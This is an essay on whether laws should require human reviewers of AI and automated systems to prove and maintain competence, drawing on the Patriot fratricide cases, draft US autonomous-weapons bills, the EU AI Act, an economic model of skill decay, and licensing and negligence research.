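Hawley argued that the Army had made two mistakes that compounded each other. It had automated much of the crew's work without thinking enough about the job this left for them, and had then trained them for that job largely through routine drills, although supervising the system required judgment about unclear situations. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic, whatever its official mode of operation, because people who lack the expertise to question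 the system do not control it.

His remedy was to redesign the operator's role and raise the crew's expertise. More of the same drills would not have been enough, because a crew can become very fast at a procedure without learning when it is the wrong one.

Hawley's argument resembles Bainbridge's, but the failures he describes are mainly misplaced trust and missing knowledge. Skill decay explains these failures less well, because crews who had never learned to recognise false alarms could not have lost that skill. The Patriot case therefore supports testing operators before they start work more directly than it supports retesting them every year.

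Even the case for initial testing is only suggestive. The Tornado might have survived if its transponder had worked, the classification criteria had been narrower, or the battery had been properly connected to other units. The inquiry shows that poor training contributed, but we can't tell from a few incidents with so many causes how many a better-trained crew would have prevented.

### Time, turnover and rare errors

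The Nevada referee can spend half an hour on a difficult draft, but the Tornado crew had about a minute, and other crews may have only seconds. A written exam, or an exercise without a clock, would show little about how well crews decide under that time pressure. The lack of time is also one reason Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy pilot, proposes certifying weapons instead of relying on operators.

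Hesitating can also kill people. If the object approaching the Patriot battery had been an anti-radiation missile, a crew that waited for more information might have died. The directive's definition of minimising failures reflects this trade-off, since it excludes reducing risk "by never engaging targets". A test of operators would therefore also have to count the justified launches they blocked, since an operator who blocked every launch would leave the base undefended.

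Military crews also change often. A conscript who serves for 12 months and spends the first four in training would leave after eight months in the job, before an annual retest was due. An armed force that relies on conscripts would need a demanding test at the start, or retests every few weeks. Professional soldiers stay longer, but they move between posts, so a crew that passed a test together may soon have new members. The old result is then weak evidence of how the new crew will share information and challenge one another.

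The hardest problem may be that operators see so few errors. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights, 60 Patriot units and nine Iraqi ballistic-missile attacks over 30 days of major combat. The three incidents involving friendly aircraft directly affected at most three units. In at least 57 of the 60 units, a crew that trusted the software completely could have finished the war with the same clean record as one that checked it carefully.

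Crews in that position can't learn from their own mistakes, and their commanders can't use the record to find out who is competent. They need simulated errors, or reports of errors and near misses from other units. Enemies make this harder by using jamming and decoys to create new kinds of error, so test cases from the last war may not resemble the mistakes a system makes in the next one.

### The UN talks and the Political Declaration

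Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Much of the work takes place in a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 contains wording that the experts had provisionally agreed on, though nothing was final until they had agreed on everything.

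The experts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under their text, states should train operators and everyone in the responsible chain of command. The people who use these weapons should understand the "capabilities and limitations of the autonomous functions" in the circumstances they are likely to face. The training provision covers more people than the American duty to certify, which applies only to operators.

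Under the text, states should also take measures to prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". This goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act, which only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency. But a state could claim to comply by adding a warning to its training slides. The text includes no test of whether operators understand the weapon or resist its mistakes, so it is still at about step 3.

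Its provisions on modified weapons follow the same pattern as the American directive. If a change significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, states should review whether the weapon still complies with the law of war. If an update changes how the software tells a military lorry from a civilian one, for example, lawyers should re-examine the weapon, but no clause expressly calls for retraining the operator. The training provision does apply "throughout the entire life cycle" of a weapon where relevant, which a careful government could take to include new training after an update.

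On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported that month in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft the text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is non-binding. The United States launched it in 2023, and dozens of countries have endorsed it. It covers military AI in general, including software that only advises a commander. States that endorse it say they should train the people who use these systems, and those who approve their use, to understand them well enough to make sound judgments in context and reduce the risk of automation bias.

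The declaration sets out a result that training should achieve, whereas a record that training took place can satisfy the directive's certification duty. But the declaration lets each government decide when its personnel understand enough, and it doesn't provide for an outside check.

### Proficiency tests in the US Senate's bills

Draft American legislation comes closest to a retesting rule for weapons operators. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee's text on autonomous weapons largely follows a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and takes substantial parts from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The two source bills treat the operator quite differently.

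Coons and Reed's proposed *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would write into law the directive's check on training before a weapon is fielded. Each approval would expire after three years, and the Pentagon would then have to verify again that training for the weapon allows operators to exercise appropriate judgment. This sets a retest interval for the weapon and its training programme, but an individual operator could go through several cycles without taking a test.

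The bill also divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels. A weapon is at Level 1 if a failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. These levels describe how much harm the weapon could do but do not specify what the human has to know or decide.

The directive excuses certain operator-supervised defensive weapons from senior review but still requires the services to certify their operators' training. The Coons-Reed bill would exempt operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks from its policy on human oversight and from its review and training requirements. A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would probably qualify for the bill's exemption, although its crew would face the same decision as the crew that shot down the Tornado.

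Kelly's version, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), comes much closer to testing the person. It would require "regular proficiency assessments in manual target identification, threat assessment, and engagement procedures", with the stated aim that operators can carry on when the autonomous system is unavailable or unreliable. In effect, the Pentagon would have to keep measuring what operators can do without the machine, including detection.

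That would put the bill between steps 4 and 5. It sets no interval or pass mark and does not require a failing operator to stop work. It also tests a different skill from the one an overseer needs, since an operator who identifies targets very well by hand may still defer to the machine. Testing for that would require exercises in which the system is switched on and makes mistakes. Kelly's bill does call for certification in "human-machine teaming, not just system operation", which could include such exercises if the Pentagon chose to add them.

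The bill would also require the Pentagon's training programmes to include "continuous retraining tied to software updates and system changes". For software that changes every month, this could take up a lot of a crew's time, and the bill does not distinguish a new target-recognition model from a minor correction to a menu. A workable rule would probably need a threshold for retraining, like the one that triggers a new senior review under the directive.

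Kelly proposes a central store of incidents and near misses, modelled on aviation reporting systems, to deal with rare errors. A crew that had never seen its own system mistake an aircraft for a missile could then train on another crew's case.

The committee kept the incident store, according to Liang. Liang's summary also lists human supervision, manual fallback and record-keeping, but not proficiency assessments. A separate provision from Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton would have the Pentagon study how AI use affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". The results could show whether operators need retesting and how often.

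Much of the political interest is in who is held responsible for a death. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that Congress was responding to a fear of civilian casualties "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". The House version of the defence bill would require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force, according to Basumallik and colleagues. These procedures would help investigators identify who was responsible, but that person might know no more about the system's errors than the Tornado crew did.

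The Senate's draft may not pass. A vote to open debate on it failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). But the Pentagon does not need to wait for Congress to set a retest interval for operators. In June President Trump ordered it to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that, and the department could set the interval in any of those annual reviews.

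## The case for requiring proof of competence and regular retesting

Legislators allow risky AI systems partly because a human reviewer is supposed to catch the remaining errors. They cannot rely on reviewers to do this if nobody has tested whether they can. Reviewers also lose skill when AI does the work they used to do, and employers will not pay enough to preserve it. The law should therefore set a minimum level of skill and require reviewers to show at regular intervals that they still meet it. Regulators could set a retest interval for civilian reviewers as well as for weapons operators.

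Legislators rely on human reviewers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls human oversight a critical and "perhaps final" safeguard, and says the EU's AI Act requires it to reduce risks that technical measures cannot remove. How much oversight reduces those risks depends on the reviewer. In the Nevada example, one referee let 20 wrong rulings through and the other let through all 100. A regulator cannot tell which referee a group of reviewers resembles without measuring their performance.

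*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways of checking compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that someone has warned the referees about trusting the system too much and that there is a stop button. Or the auditor could have the referees monitor the system for a set time and record whether they find and correct its errors. Both referees could pass the checklist, but only one would do well in the trial.

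The argument for repeating the trial is that skill does not last. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) takes this view, as does Bainbridge. It gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, may be less able to sense that someone has deliberately left out a clause. Studies of colonoscopy and manual flying have found weaker unaided performance among people who routinely use automation, though the studies do not isolate the cause.

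People may take longer to learn how far to trust AI agents than they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an AI agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. This difference doesn't show that people will fail to adapt, so a sceptic could still argue that they will.

### How a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

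Employers could prevent the loss by paying for practice. Gan and Gan use a model to explain why employers might choose not to, even if they bear all the harm from missed errors.

The model concerns an automated checker that helps people find errors. Nevada might, for example, add a program that compares every citation in a draft ruling with current law. The referee would use its results together with her own knowledge. Sometimes the program would be unavailable, or a change in the law would leave it unable to check some appeals.

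In the model, three sources of evidence add up: what an untrained person would notice, the reviewer's skill (K) and the checker's contribution (C). If reviewers wrongly reject 5 percent of sound work, the share of errors they detect is

Φ(√(0.25 + K + C) − 1.645)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a score into a probability. The 0.25 is the untrained person's evidence. C is 2.25 for the weakest of three checkers, 6.25 for the middle one and 16 for the strongest, and it falls to zero when the checker fails.

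The formula gives diminishing returns to evidence. Raising a reviewer's skill from 1 to 2 increases detection by about 14 percentage points with no checker, about 9 with the weakest checker, and only about 0.2 with the strongest, because hardly any errors are left to find. An employer who installs the strongest checker therefore gains almost nothing from extra skill while the checker is working. The skill still helps when the checker fails, but the employer has to weigh that occasional benefit against the time constantly lost to practice, since manual work is slower.

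In the numerical illustration, the checker is unavailable 20 percent of the time in the long run, and reviewers lose 15 percent of their skill each period unless practice or training restores it. The table shows the results for organisations that choose the policy with the lowest total cost, including all the harm from errors, and whose checker then fails after working for a long time.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | One period later | Ten periods later |
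|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, the organisation stops routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails, the organisation's reviewers detect 21.5 percent of errors, not much more than the 12.6 percent that people untrained for the task would find. The organisation starts rebuilding their skill at once, so they recover, but most of the damage would come early.

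The table's figures come from a model rather than from measurements, and a "period" has no fixed length, so Nevada cannot use them to estimate how many errors its referees would miss. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. In a simpler two-period version of the model, Gan and Gan prove that a better checker never increases how much an organisation invests in skill, provided that skill adds less when the checker is better.

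That condition can fail when a tool makes expertise more valuable, such as a program that finds obscure precedents only an experienced lawyer can interpret. In the model, the condition holds if reviewers may wrongly reject more than about 2.3 percent of sound work, or if the working checker would detect at least half of the errors without any specialist skill. An employer whose tool complements its staff might have good reason to train its staff more.

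### Lowest expected cost and guaranteed detection

For the organisation with the strongest checker, letting skill decline is sensible if the aim is to keep down the total cost of errors and training. Over a long run of good and bad periods, it misses 8.8 percent of errors, while the organisation with the weakest checker misses 15.0 percent. It does worse during outages, missing 41.3 percent against 23.0 percent, but outages are uncommon.

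A legislator might instead want a guarantee that reviewers will detect at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails, however seldom that happens. An unlikely outage has little effect on an average, but reviewers must still meet a minimum standard when one occurs. In the table, the organisation with the strongest checker would fall far short of this standard, even though it pays for every error it misses.

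Meeting the standard can be affordable. In an illustration where organisations start from the same level of skill, those with the two weaker checkers would meet the 50 percent minimum without extra spending. The one with the strongest checker would have to spend about 15 percent more than its cheapest policy costs, but its total cost would still be less than half that of the organisation with the weakest checker. The requirement would therefore use up only a small part of the savings from better technology.

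A minimum also has the practical advantage that it doesn't depend on estimating how often the checker will fail and for how long. An organisation that minimises expected cost needs that estimate, which is difficult to make when it has seen few failures or none. A minimum also protects better when errors and outages happen together, for example because one software change breaks the checker and introduces new mistakes, or because an attacker waits for an outage.

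Organisations underinvest in skill even more when they bear only part of the harm from errors. If a wrong ruling denies someone unemployment benefits, she may fall behind on her rent, while the agency pays only for the next appeal. In the illustration, an organisation with the middle checker detects 50 percent of errors at the start of an outage if it bears all the harm, but 23 percent if it bears 30 percent. An organisation that bears less than about 3 percent never invests in skill.

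Employers may also invest too little for other reasons. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, argue that the usual calculations cover transaction costs, processing time and error rates but leave out the loss of judgment that staff have built through experience. If so, the model overestimates employers' foresight, since it assumes that they anticipate this loss. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which finds that motivating people to oversee AI may become harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

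Employers may also worry that trained staff will leave. In the model of *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a firm cannot fully keep the skills it develops in workers who can move to other firms. But workers may prefer firms that improve their skills, so mobility does not always reduce investment in training. Staff turnover is therefore a weaker argument for a legal minimum than uncompensated harm.

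### Why retraining after a failure comes too late

Gan and Gan use simple arithmetic to show why an employer's promise to retrain its reviewers if the checker fails may not protect anyone. Suppose the required level of skill is 1, reviewers lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and training takes four periods to have any effect. A team whose skill is exactly 1 when the checker fails meets the requirement that day, but its skill then falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 before the new training begins to help.

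To stay at or above 1 for all four decisions, the team must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. Its skill then falls to 1.235, 1.111 and finally 1. The required margin grows quickly with the delay. If training took eight periods, the team would have to start at about 2.09. The margin could be smaller if training was already under way before the failure, or if manual work during the outage kept people in practice.

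If skill fades between annual tests, a reviewer who only just passes will soon fall below the required level, so the pass mark needs to be above that level or the tests need to be more frequent. A certificate from before the tool arrived is even weaker evidence of current skill. If all practice and training stopped, a team that detected 75 percent of errors unaided would drop below 50 percent by the fifth period at the model's loss rate of 15 percent per period.

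### When an organisation needs fewer skilled reviewers

Human skill is only one way to get through an outage. Gan and Gan note that a second automated checker may still work, outside experts may arrive in time, or the organisation may be able to delay decisions safely or suspend the service. It may then need few or no skilled reviewers in reserve. A bank could hold loan applications for a day while it repaired its checker. But a Patriot crew couldn't wait with a missile approaching, and a claimant who needs her benefits to pay the rent can't wait long.

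The organisation could also accept more false alarms. If its reviewers rejected 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent, the team with the strongest checker would detect 50.6 percent of errors at the start of an outage instead of 21.5 percent. This would meet the 50 percent minimum with no extra skill, but somebody would have to deal with the rejected sound work.

A rule requiring every organisation to keep the same reserve of skilled people would therefore waste money. The model better supports a rule that requires a certain level of protection and lets organisations show that a backup tool or a safe shutdown provides it.

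A more basic objection is that, in the table, the organisation with the least skilled reviewers catches the most errors while the checkers work. A legislator who cares mainly about normal conditions might reasonably prefer a better checker to better-trained people. The case for a minimum level of skill is much stronger where checkers can fail suddenly or unnoticed. It also depends on how quickly skill fades and whether cheap training can preserve it.

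The model also leaves out automation bias. A referee might find every wrong citation when tested without the tool, then sign an incorrect draft because the tool had approved it. A legal minimum for unaided detection would not address that failure, so a complete test would also have to measure how reviewers perform with the tool.

### Liability, insurance and public money

If employers neglect reviewers' skill because other people bear the harm, legislators could make employers pay for that harm instead of requiring tests. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* proposes that organisations should be liable if they fail to train staff for an AI system's failures. For instance, a hospital could be negligent if it gave doctors no simulation training for cases in which its diagnostic AI invents a finding or shows bias. Liability would give the hospital a reason to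 train its doctors, but a court would usually examine the training only after a patient had been hurt. In the model, even an organisation that pays for all the harm may let skill fall below the minimum.

Contracts could reveal competence earlier. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Andreas Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, models a provider that promises to pay its client if both the AI and the provider's human fallback fail. A large enough promise would show that the provider trusted its own people. Suppose a failure costs the client €100,000, but the client can prove only half of such failures. The provider would have to promise €200,000 for each proven failure to cover the client's loss on average.

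Courts may refuse to enforce a payment that far exceeds the actual loss. Bauer assumes in the model that US courts would enforce only ordinary compensation, in which case the promise no longer distinguishes competent providers from the rest. English law is more flexible, but Bauer knows of no court that has accepted preserving human skill as a reason for a larger payment.

Insurance has a similar weakness. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) argues that more liability cover does not help buyers tell whether reviewers have kept their skills unless insurers inspect how people review the AI's work. To do this properly, insurers would probably need tests similar to those a regulator could require.

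*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes public funding for "flight simulators for work", which would keep a reserve of experts in practice for a crisis. Public funding would suit skills that benefit society more than any one employer. But the government would still have a reason to test the people who used the simulators, because paying for practice doesn't show who has kept their skill.

### Proposals for practice and recertification

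Several authors have proposed rules or routines for keeping reviewers competent, some of which involve only practice. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice to preserve clinicians' independent reasoning. The World Economic Forum article says structured practice without AI should be an institutional requirement. It also says oversight rules should require "a demonstrated ability to override the system", which makes it one of the few proposals aimed at legislators. It does not specify a test, pass mark or retesting interval.

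*The enrichment paradox* (2026) estimates how much practice might be enough. In its simulation, one AI-free day in a five-day week left people with 92 percent more capability than they had without mandatory practice, but reduced productivity by about 20 percent on those days. Results from simulated people are a weak basis for telling a real agency to set aside one day a week.

Other proposals add a test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software built and tested by AI, says reviewers should be able to do the task unaided and maintain that ability through scheduled practice. It proposes judging their competence by periodically measuring the share of planted errors they catch without help. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular unaided work and planted errors, and suggest that reviewers who miss an error could take a break, move to other work or be retrained. They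 warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge staff performance, and that reviewers may learn to score well without overseeing the AI any better. They address developers and deployers rather than lawmakers.

The forum post *proving human fallback before ai runs the system* proposes testing whether a whole chemical plant could run for 72 hours without AI. Staff would practise in drills, with a target such as bringing a unit under stable manual control within 30 minutes. This would show whether the plant could cope, but a few experienced operators might make up for colleagues who could not manage alone.

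*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) proposes a scheme for governing groups of AI agents in finance. A bank would measure its reviewers' competence before automating their work, then give them periodic exercises on realistic cases. The people accountable for oversight would also have to complete a minimum amount of practice and be recertified, and the bank would keep records for auditors. All three authors work at Santander's AI lab, but they present the scheme as a research design, not as the bank's practice or a reading of current law.

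Gan and Gan come closest to step 5 of the ladder, maintained competence. They suggest that organisations could borrow three elements from the rules for American reactor operators: a minimum volume of unaided checking, a periodic unaided test on cases with known answers, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. The required amount of practice would depend on how many errors reviewers need to detect, not on a fixed number of hours. A Nevada referee, for example, would have to decide enough appeals without the AI tool to remain able to detect that many errors. Gan and Gan do not argue that the law should require these measures.

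## The case for a general duty left to the organisations that use AI

A legislator could accept that reviewers need skill and can lose it, but still let each employer decide how to preserve it. Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act already leaves this choice to the deployer. Supporters of a general duty argue that no single test would suit every kind of work for which organisations use AI. They add that AI systems change too fast for the law to fix a syllabus, and that an employer knows its own work better than a regulator does. Technical standards and the courts can supply the detail.

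### Different work and changing systems

An official who checks family-aid payments is easy to test, because the rules fix the right payment. A border guard who confirms face matches needs a different test, with pairs of photographs. A recruiter who reviews an AI ranking of job applicants is harder to test, because two good managers might rank the same applicants differently. An exam that suited all three would have to leave out most of what matters in each job, and would probably end up testing general knowledge about AI.

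Chinmayi Sharma argues in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) that a regulation can require companies to "red-team" a model, which means attacking it to find faults, but can't prescribe how to do this well because the best methods keep changing. Sharma would have AI engineers get licences from a body of fellow engineers, who would write and update the standards. The proposal concerns people who build AI, but rules for those who review it can also go out of date. If Nevada's appeals tool has stopped citing the wrong law, a test built around wrong citations would prepare referees for a mistake the tool no longer makes.

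These are good reasons not to write test questions into a statute, but weaker reasons not to require testing, because a law could require each deployer to test its reviewers on the errors its system currently makes. Frequent updates also make an old certificate less informative, which is a reason to test more often.

### Why the EU loosened the literacy duty

The EU weighed similar arguments when it rewrote Article 4 of the AI Act, the general duty on staff AI literacy. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to remove the duty from companies and have the Commission and national governments encourage literacy instead. It argued that the duty was ineffective because a "one-size-fits-all solution" did not suit every provider and deployer, and that the duty burdened smaller firms in particular.

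During the negotiations, the law firm A&O Shearman reported that the European Parliament wanted a binding duty, while the Council preferred non-binding encouragement. The final law kept a weaker duty on companies. Its Recital 8 repeats the points about suitability and burden but drops the claim that the old duty was ineffective.

The evidence on burden comes mainly from a September 2025 survey reported in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). The Commission surveyed companies that had pledged to follow parts of the AI Act early, and received 44 responses. About 54 percent of those who answered the question said that uncertainty about Article 4 had cost them extra money, even though they were already training their staff. Some 36 percent put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and 17 percent at between €10,000 and €50,000.

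Large companies were overrepresented, and many firms would train their staff without a legal duty, so the Commission's staff assumed a much lower average of €1,000 per company, a figure nobody had measured. They multiplied it by the roughly 222,750 EU companies with ten or more employees that use AI to estimate savings of up to €222.75 million a year. That is between half and three quarters of all the savings they expected from the changes to the AI Act.

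The survey also gives only limited support to a looser duty, because its answers support clearer rules at least as well. Companies were spending money because they could not tell what a "sufficient" level of literacy was, and 75 percent of respondents named ambiguous requirements and missing guidance as a challenge in implementing the Act. A defined test with a pass mark would remove much of that uncertainty, although companies would have to pay for it.

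Business groups wanted flexibility. *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry trade association DIGITALEUROPE, described Article 4 as an "obligation of means", which requires reasonable steps but no measurable result. It asked for a grace period on enforcement, with no new guidance, codes of practice or reporting during that period. It warned that separate EU and national initiatives could turn a flexible duty into a shifting set of expectations.

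On high-risk systems, however, DIGITALEUROPE argued that companies could not realistically comply without detailed harmonised standards. The two positions are compatible, because a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply, while informal guidance offers no such protection. But the standards are late, so deployers cannot yet use them to determine how good their reviewers must be. In February 2026 the association expected several of them in late 2026 or 2027, and said industry usually needs at least another 12 months to put them into practice.

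The Commission made no formal impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, accused it of using a procedure meant for minor corrections to make far-reaching changes. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* called the savings estimates for the wider package "overly simplistic and one-sided". That criticism seems fair for the literacy duty, since the calculation includes what companies would save but leaves out the cost of errors that better-trained staff might have caught.

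The Commission's reasons apply less well to reviewers of high-risk systems. Article 4 covers every workplace use of AI, including a shop assistant who drafts advertisements with a chatbot. The Commission's staff estimated that high-risk systems make up no more than 5 to 15 percent of AI applications, and the Commission deliberately kept the duty to assign trained and competent people to oversee them. Someone could consistently think that the old Article 4 was too demanding for the shop and that a benefits agency should have to do more than Article 26(2) requires.

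### What economists have found about licensing

A law that barred people from reviewing AI outputs until they passed a test would work somewhat like an occupational licence. Kleiner and Soltas estimated the economic cost of such licences in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2022). They used differences between states and occupations in the share of workers who hold a mandatory state licence, a design they described in *Occupational Licensing, Human Capital, and Labor Supply* (2018). In their model, a licence can both keep people out of an occupation and improve the service.

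They found that licensing raised wages and hours per worker but reduced employment. On average, it reduced the occupation's surplus, the net benefit to workers and consumers, by 12 percent. Workers bore 70 percent of the loss and consumers 30 percent. Consumers valued the licensed service more, which offset 80 percent of the rise in prices. If licensing added $10 to a bill, customers would value the service about $8 more and end up $2 worse off. Higher wages made up for only 60 percent of what workers spent on qualifying.

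*How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries*, from the Mercatus Center, offers similar evidence. It uses data from 2017 to 2022 and compares occupations within the same state and year. A 10 percent rise in regulatory restrictions led to 3.3 percent higher hourly wages and 4.4 percent lower employment, with both effects concentrated in low-wage jobs. If a reviewer test had similar effects, agencies would pay more for fewer reviewers. An agency on a fixed budget might then give each reviewer more drafts to check, and the rush might undo some of the benefit of having more skilled reviewers.

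An internal test should cost workers much less than a licence. The Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license* explains that the main cost of a licence to workers is the wages they give up while qualifying. A reviewer would take an internal test in paid hours, and one who failed could do other work for the same employer while practising. The difference in cost shrinks if the government sets the pass mark and a reviewer who fails cannot review for any employer, because the test is then effectively a licence.

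The estimates also concern occupations that some states license and others do not. They show little about surgeons, whom every state licenses, and a person who checks an AI diagnosis may be more like a surgeon than like workers in those occupations.

Another difference is that the people who benefit from a skilled reviewer may not be the ones who pay for the review. Kleiner and Soltas infer the value of better service from what customers will pay for it. A benefits claimant doesn't choose or pay the referee who reviews her case, and a job applicant doesn't pay the recruiter, so a similar calculation could miss most of the benefit of a skilled reviewer. The licensing research gives legislators good reason to worry about the supply of reviewers, but it can't show whether a test would do more harm than good.

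### What a test would cost large and small deployers

Small organisations might object more than large ones to a mandatory test, because it could add proportionally more to their workload. Suppose the law requires every reviewer to take an annual test of 200 cases, which takes 10 hours at three minutes a case. If a deployer's 40 reviewers together handle 200,000 decisions a year, also at three minutes each, the tests add 4% to their review time. If another deployer has a single reviewer who handles 500, the test adds 40%.

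Someone must also prepare the cases and establish the right answers. The figures in the table are based on half an hour of preparation per case, or 100 hours in all, and €40 an hour for everyone's time, the rate the Commission's staff used in another of their estimates.

| | 40 reviewers, 200,000 decisions | One reviewer, 500 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review time per year | 10,000 hours | 25 hours |
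| Time spent taking the test | 400 hours | 10 hours |
| Addition to review time | 4% | 40% |
| Cost of taking the test, per decision | €0.08 | €0.80 |
| Cost of preparing the test, per decision | €0.02 | €8.00 |
| Total cost per decision | €0.10 | €8.80 |

The small deployer's main problem is preparing the test, which costs ten times as much as taking it. If 50 small deployers shared one set of cases, each would pay €80 for preparation instead of €4,000, and the total cost would fall to €0.96 per decision. The company that supplies the AI tool could write the cases, since it knows its customers and how the tool fails. But a shared test suits only deployers that use the same tool for similar work, and it doesn't reduce the 10 hours.

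Small deployers could also share a reviewer. If ten of them each sent their 500 decisions a year to the same person, that person would spend 250 hours a year on reviews, and the test would add 4 percent, as it does for the large deployer. But an outside reviewer would know less about each organisation's work, and that knowledge was one reason for leaving the matter to deployers.

Legislators could exempt small deployers. If the AI tool is wrong in 10 percent of cases, the small deployer's reviewer faces 50 wrong outputs a year, while the large deployer's reviewers face 20,000, so the requirement would still cover most errors. The exemption should not depend on the number of employees, because a recruitment firm with ten staff could screen a million applicants, and most EU companies are small or medium-sized. A threshold based on the number and seriousness of the decisions would fit the risk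 better. Exemptions can also spread, as when the Omnibus extended several concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones.

### Letting negligence law set the standard

Courts could adjust the duty to each deployer without a threshold in legislation. Under the Learned Hand formula, which American courts often use, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss (B < P × L). Htin proposes using this formula to define adequate human oversight.

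If testing raises the share of errors that the two deployers' reviewers catch from 70 to 80 percent, and the tool is wrong in 10 percent of cases, testing prevents one wrong decision in every 100. Leaving aside the cost of any retraining, the large deployer should test its reviewers if a wrong decision does more than €10 of harm on average (0.10 ÷ 0.01). The small one should if the harm exceeds €880. A court could therefore expect a test from a large benefits agency and excuse a small firm whose mistakes do little damage.

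Real cases would be less clear-cut. As Htin points out, a hospital may buy a diagnostic tool because it detects patterns that doctors can't see, which makes the burden of checking its output close to infinite. After an accident, courts may also assume that somebody failed to take a precaution. To give organisations more certainty in advance, Htin would have courts treat compliance with a widely recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care. Texas already has a "safe harbour" of this kind for AI developers. Htin also wants deployers to report failures and near misses to a central database, so that companies could no longer call a recorded type of error unforeseeable.

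A safe harbour requires no more of deployers than the standard it is based on. If that standard covers only good screen design and training records, the safe harbour could protect a deployer whose reviewers miss nearly every error.

Negligence law also depends on victims bringing claims. Sharma calls liability for unsafe products "too little too late", because people must wait for the harm and then prove what went wrong inside an opaque system. Many victims will not bring a claim, since a rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that the AI misread her application. Suppose only one wrong decision in 20 leads to full compensation. If the two organisations considered only their own expected payments, the large one would test its reviewers only if the average harm exceeded €200, and the small one only if it exceeded €17,600.

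European victims will get limited help from new legislation. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025 and plans no replacement. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes it easier to prove that a defective product caused harm. But an unskilled reviewer at a bank is not a defect in the software the bank bought, so a claim about the reviewer would probably depend on national negligence law.

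### Enforcing a duty that has no measure

A regulator is supposed to act before anyone needs to sue, but a general duty gives it little basis for doing so. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that a regulator is no better able than a client to verify a reviewer's ability to oversee an AI system. Even if an inspector suspected that an insurer's claims handlers caught only 20 percent of an AI tool's errors, there would be no legal minimum that they had failed to meet.

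The law could require deployers to measure their reviewers' competence but let each choose a test suited to its work. Each organisation would explain its choice, record the results and show them to the regulator on request. The "assessment" requirement in memorandum M-25-21 comes fairly close to this for US federal agencies. An insurer could still choose easy cases, but a regulator that saw results from several insurers could ask why one insurer's test seemed so much easier than the others. It could also ask an insurer whose staff caught 20 percent of errors why it considered that good enough, which it has no basis for asking today.

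## The case for regulating systems and institutions instead of reviewers

Supporters of mandatory tests and supporters of a general duty disagree about who should judge a reviewer's competence, but both expect competent reviewers to make AI systems safer. Ben Green, whose survey of 41 policies showed how widely governments rely on human oversight, doubts this. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, and that asking them to do it helps governments adopt bad systems. He thinks legislators should instead regulate the decision to use an algorithm and hold the institution responsible for it.

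### Green's evidence against human oversight

London police using live facial recognition judged the system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule tools that assess defendants before trial, usually to detain someone the tool would have released. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green also cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

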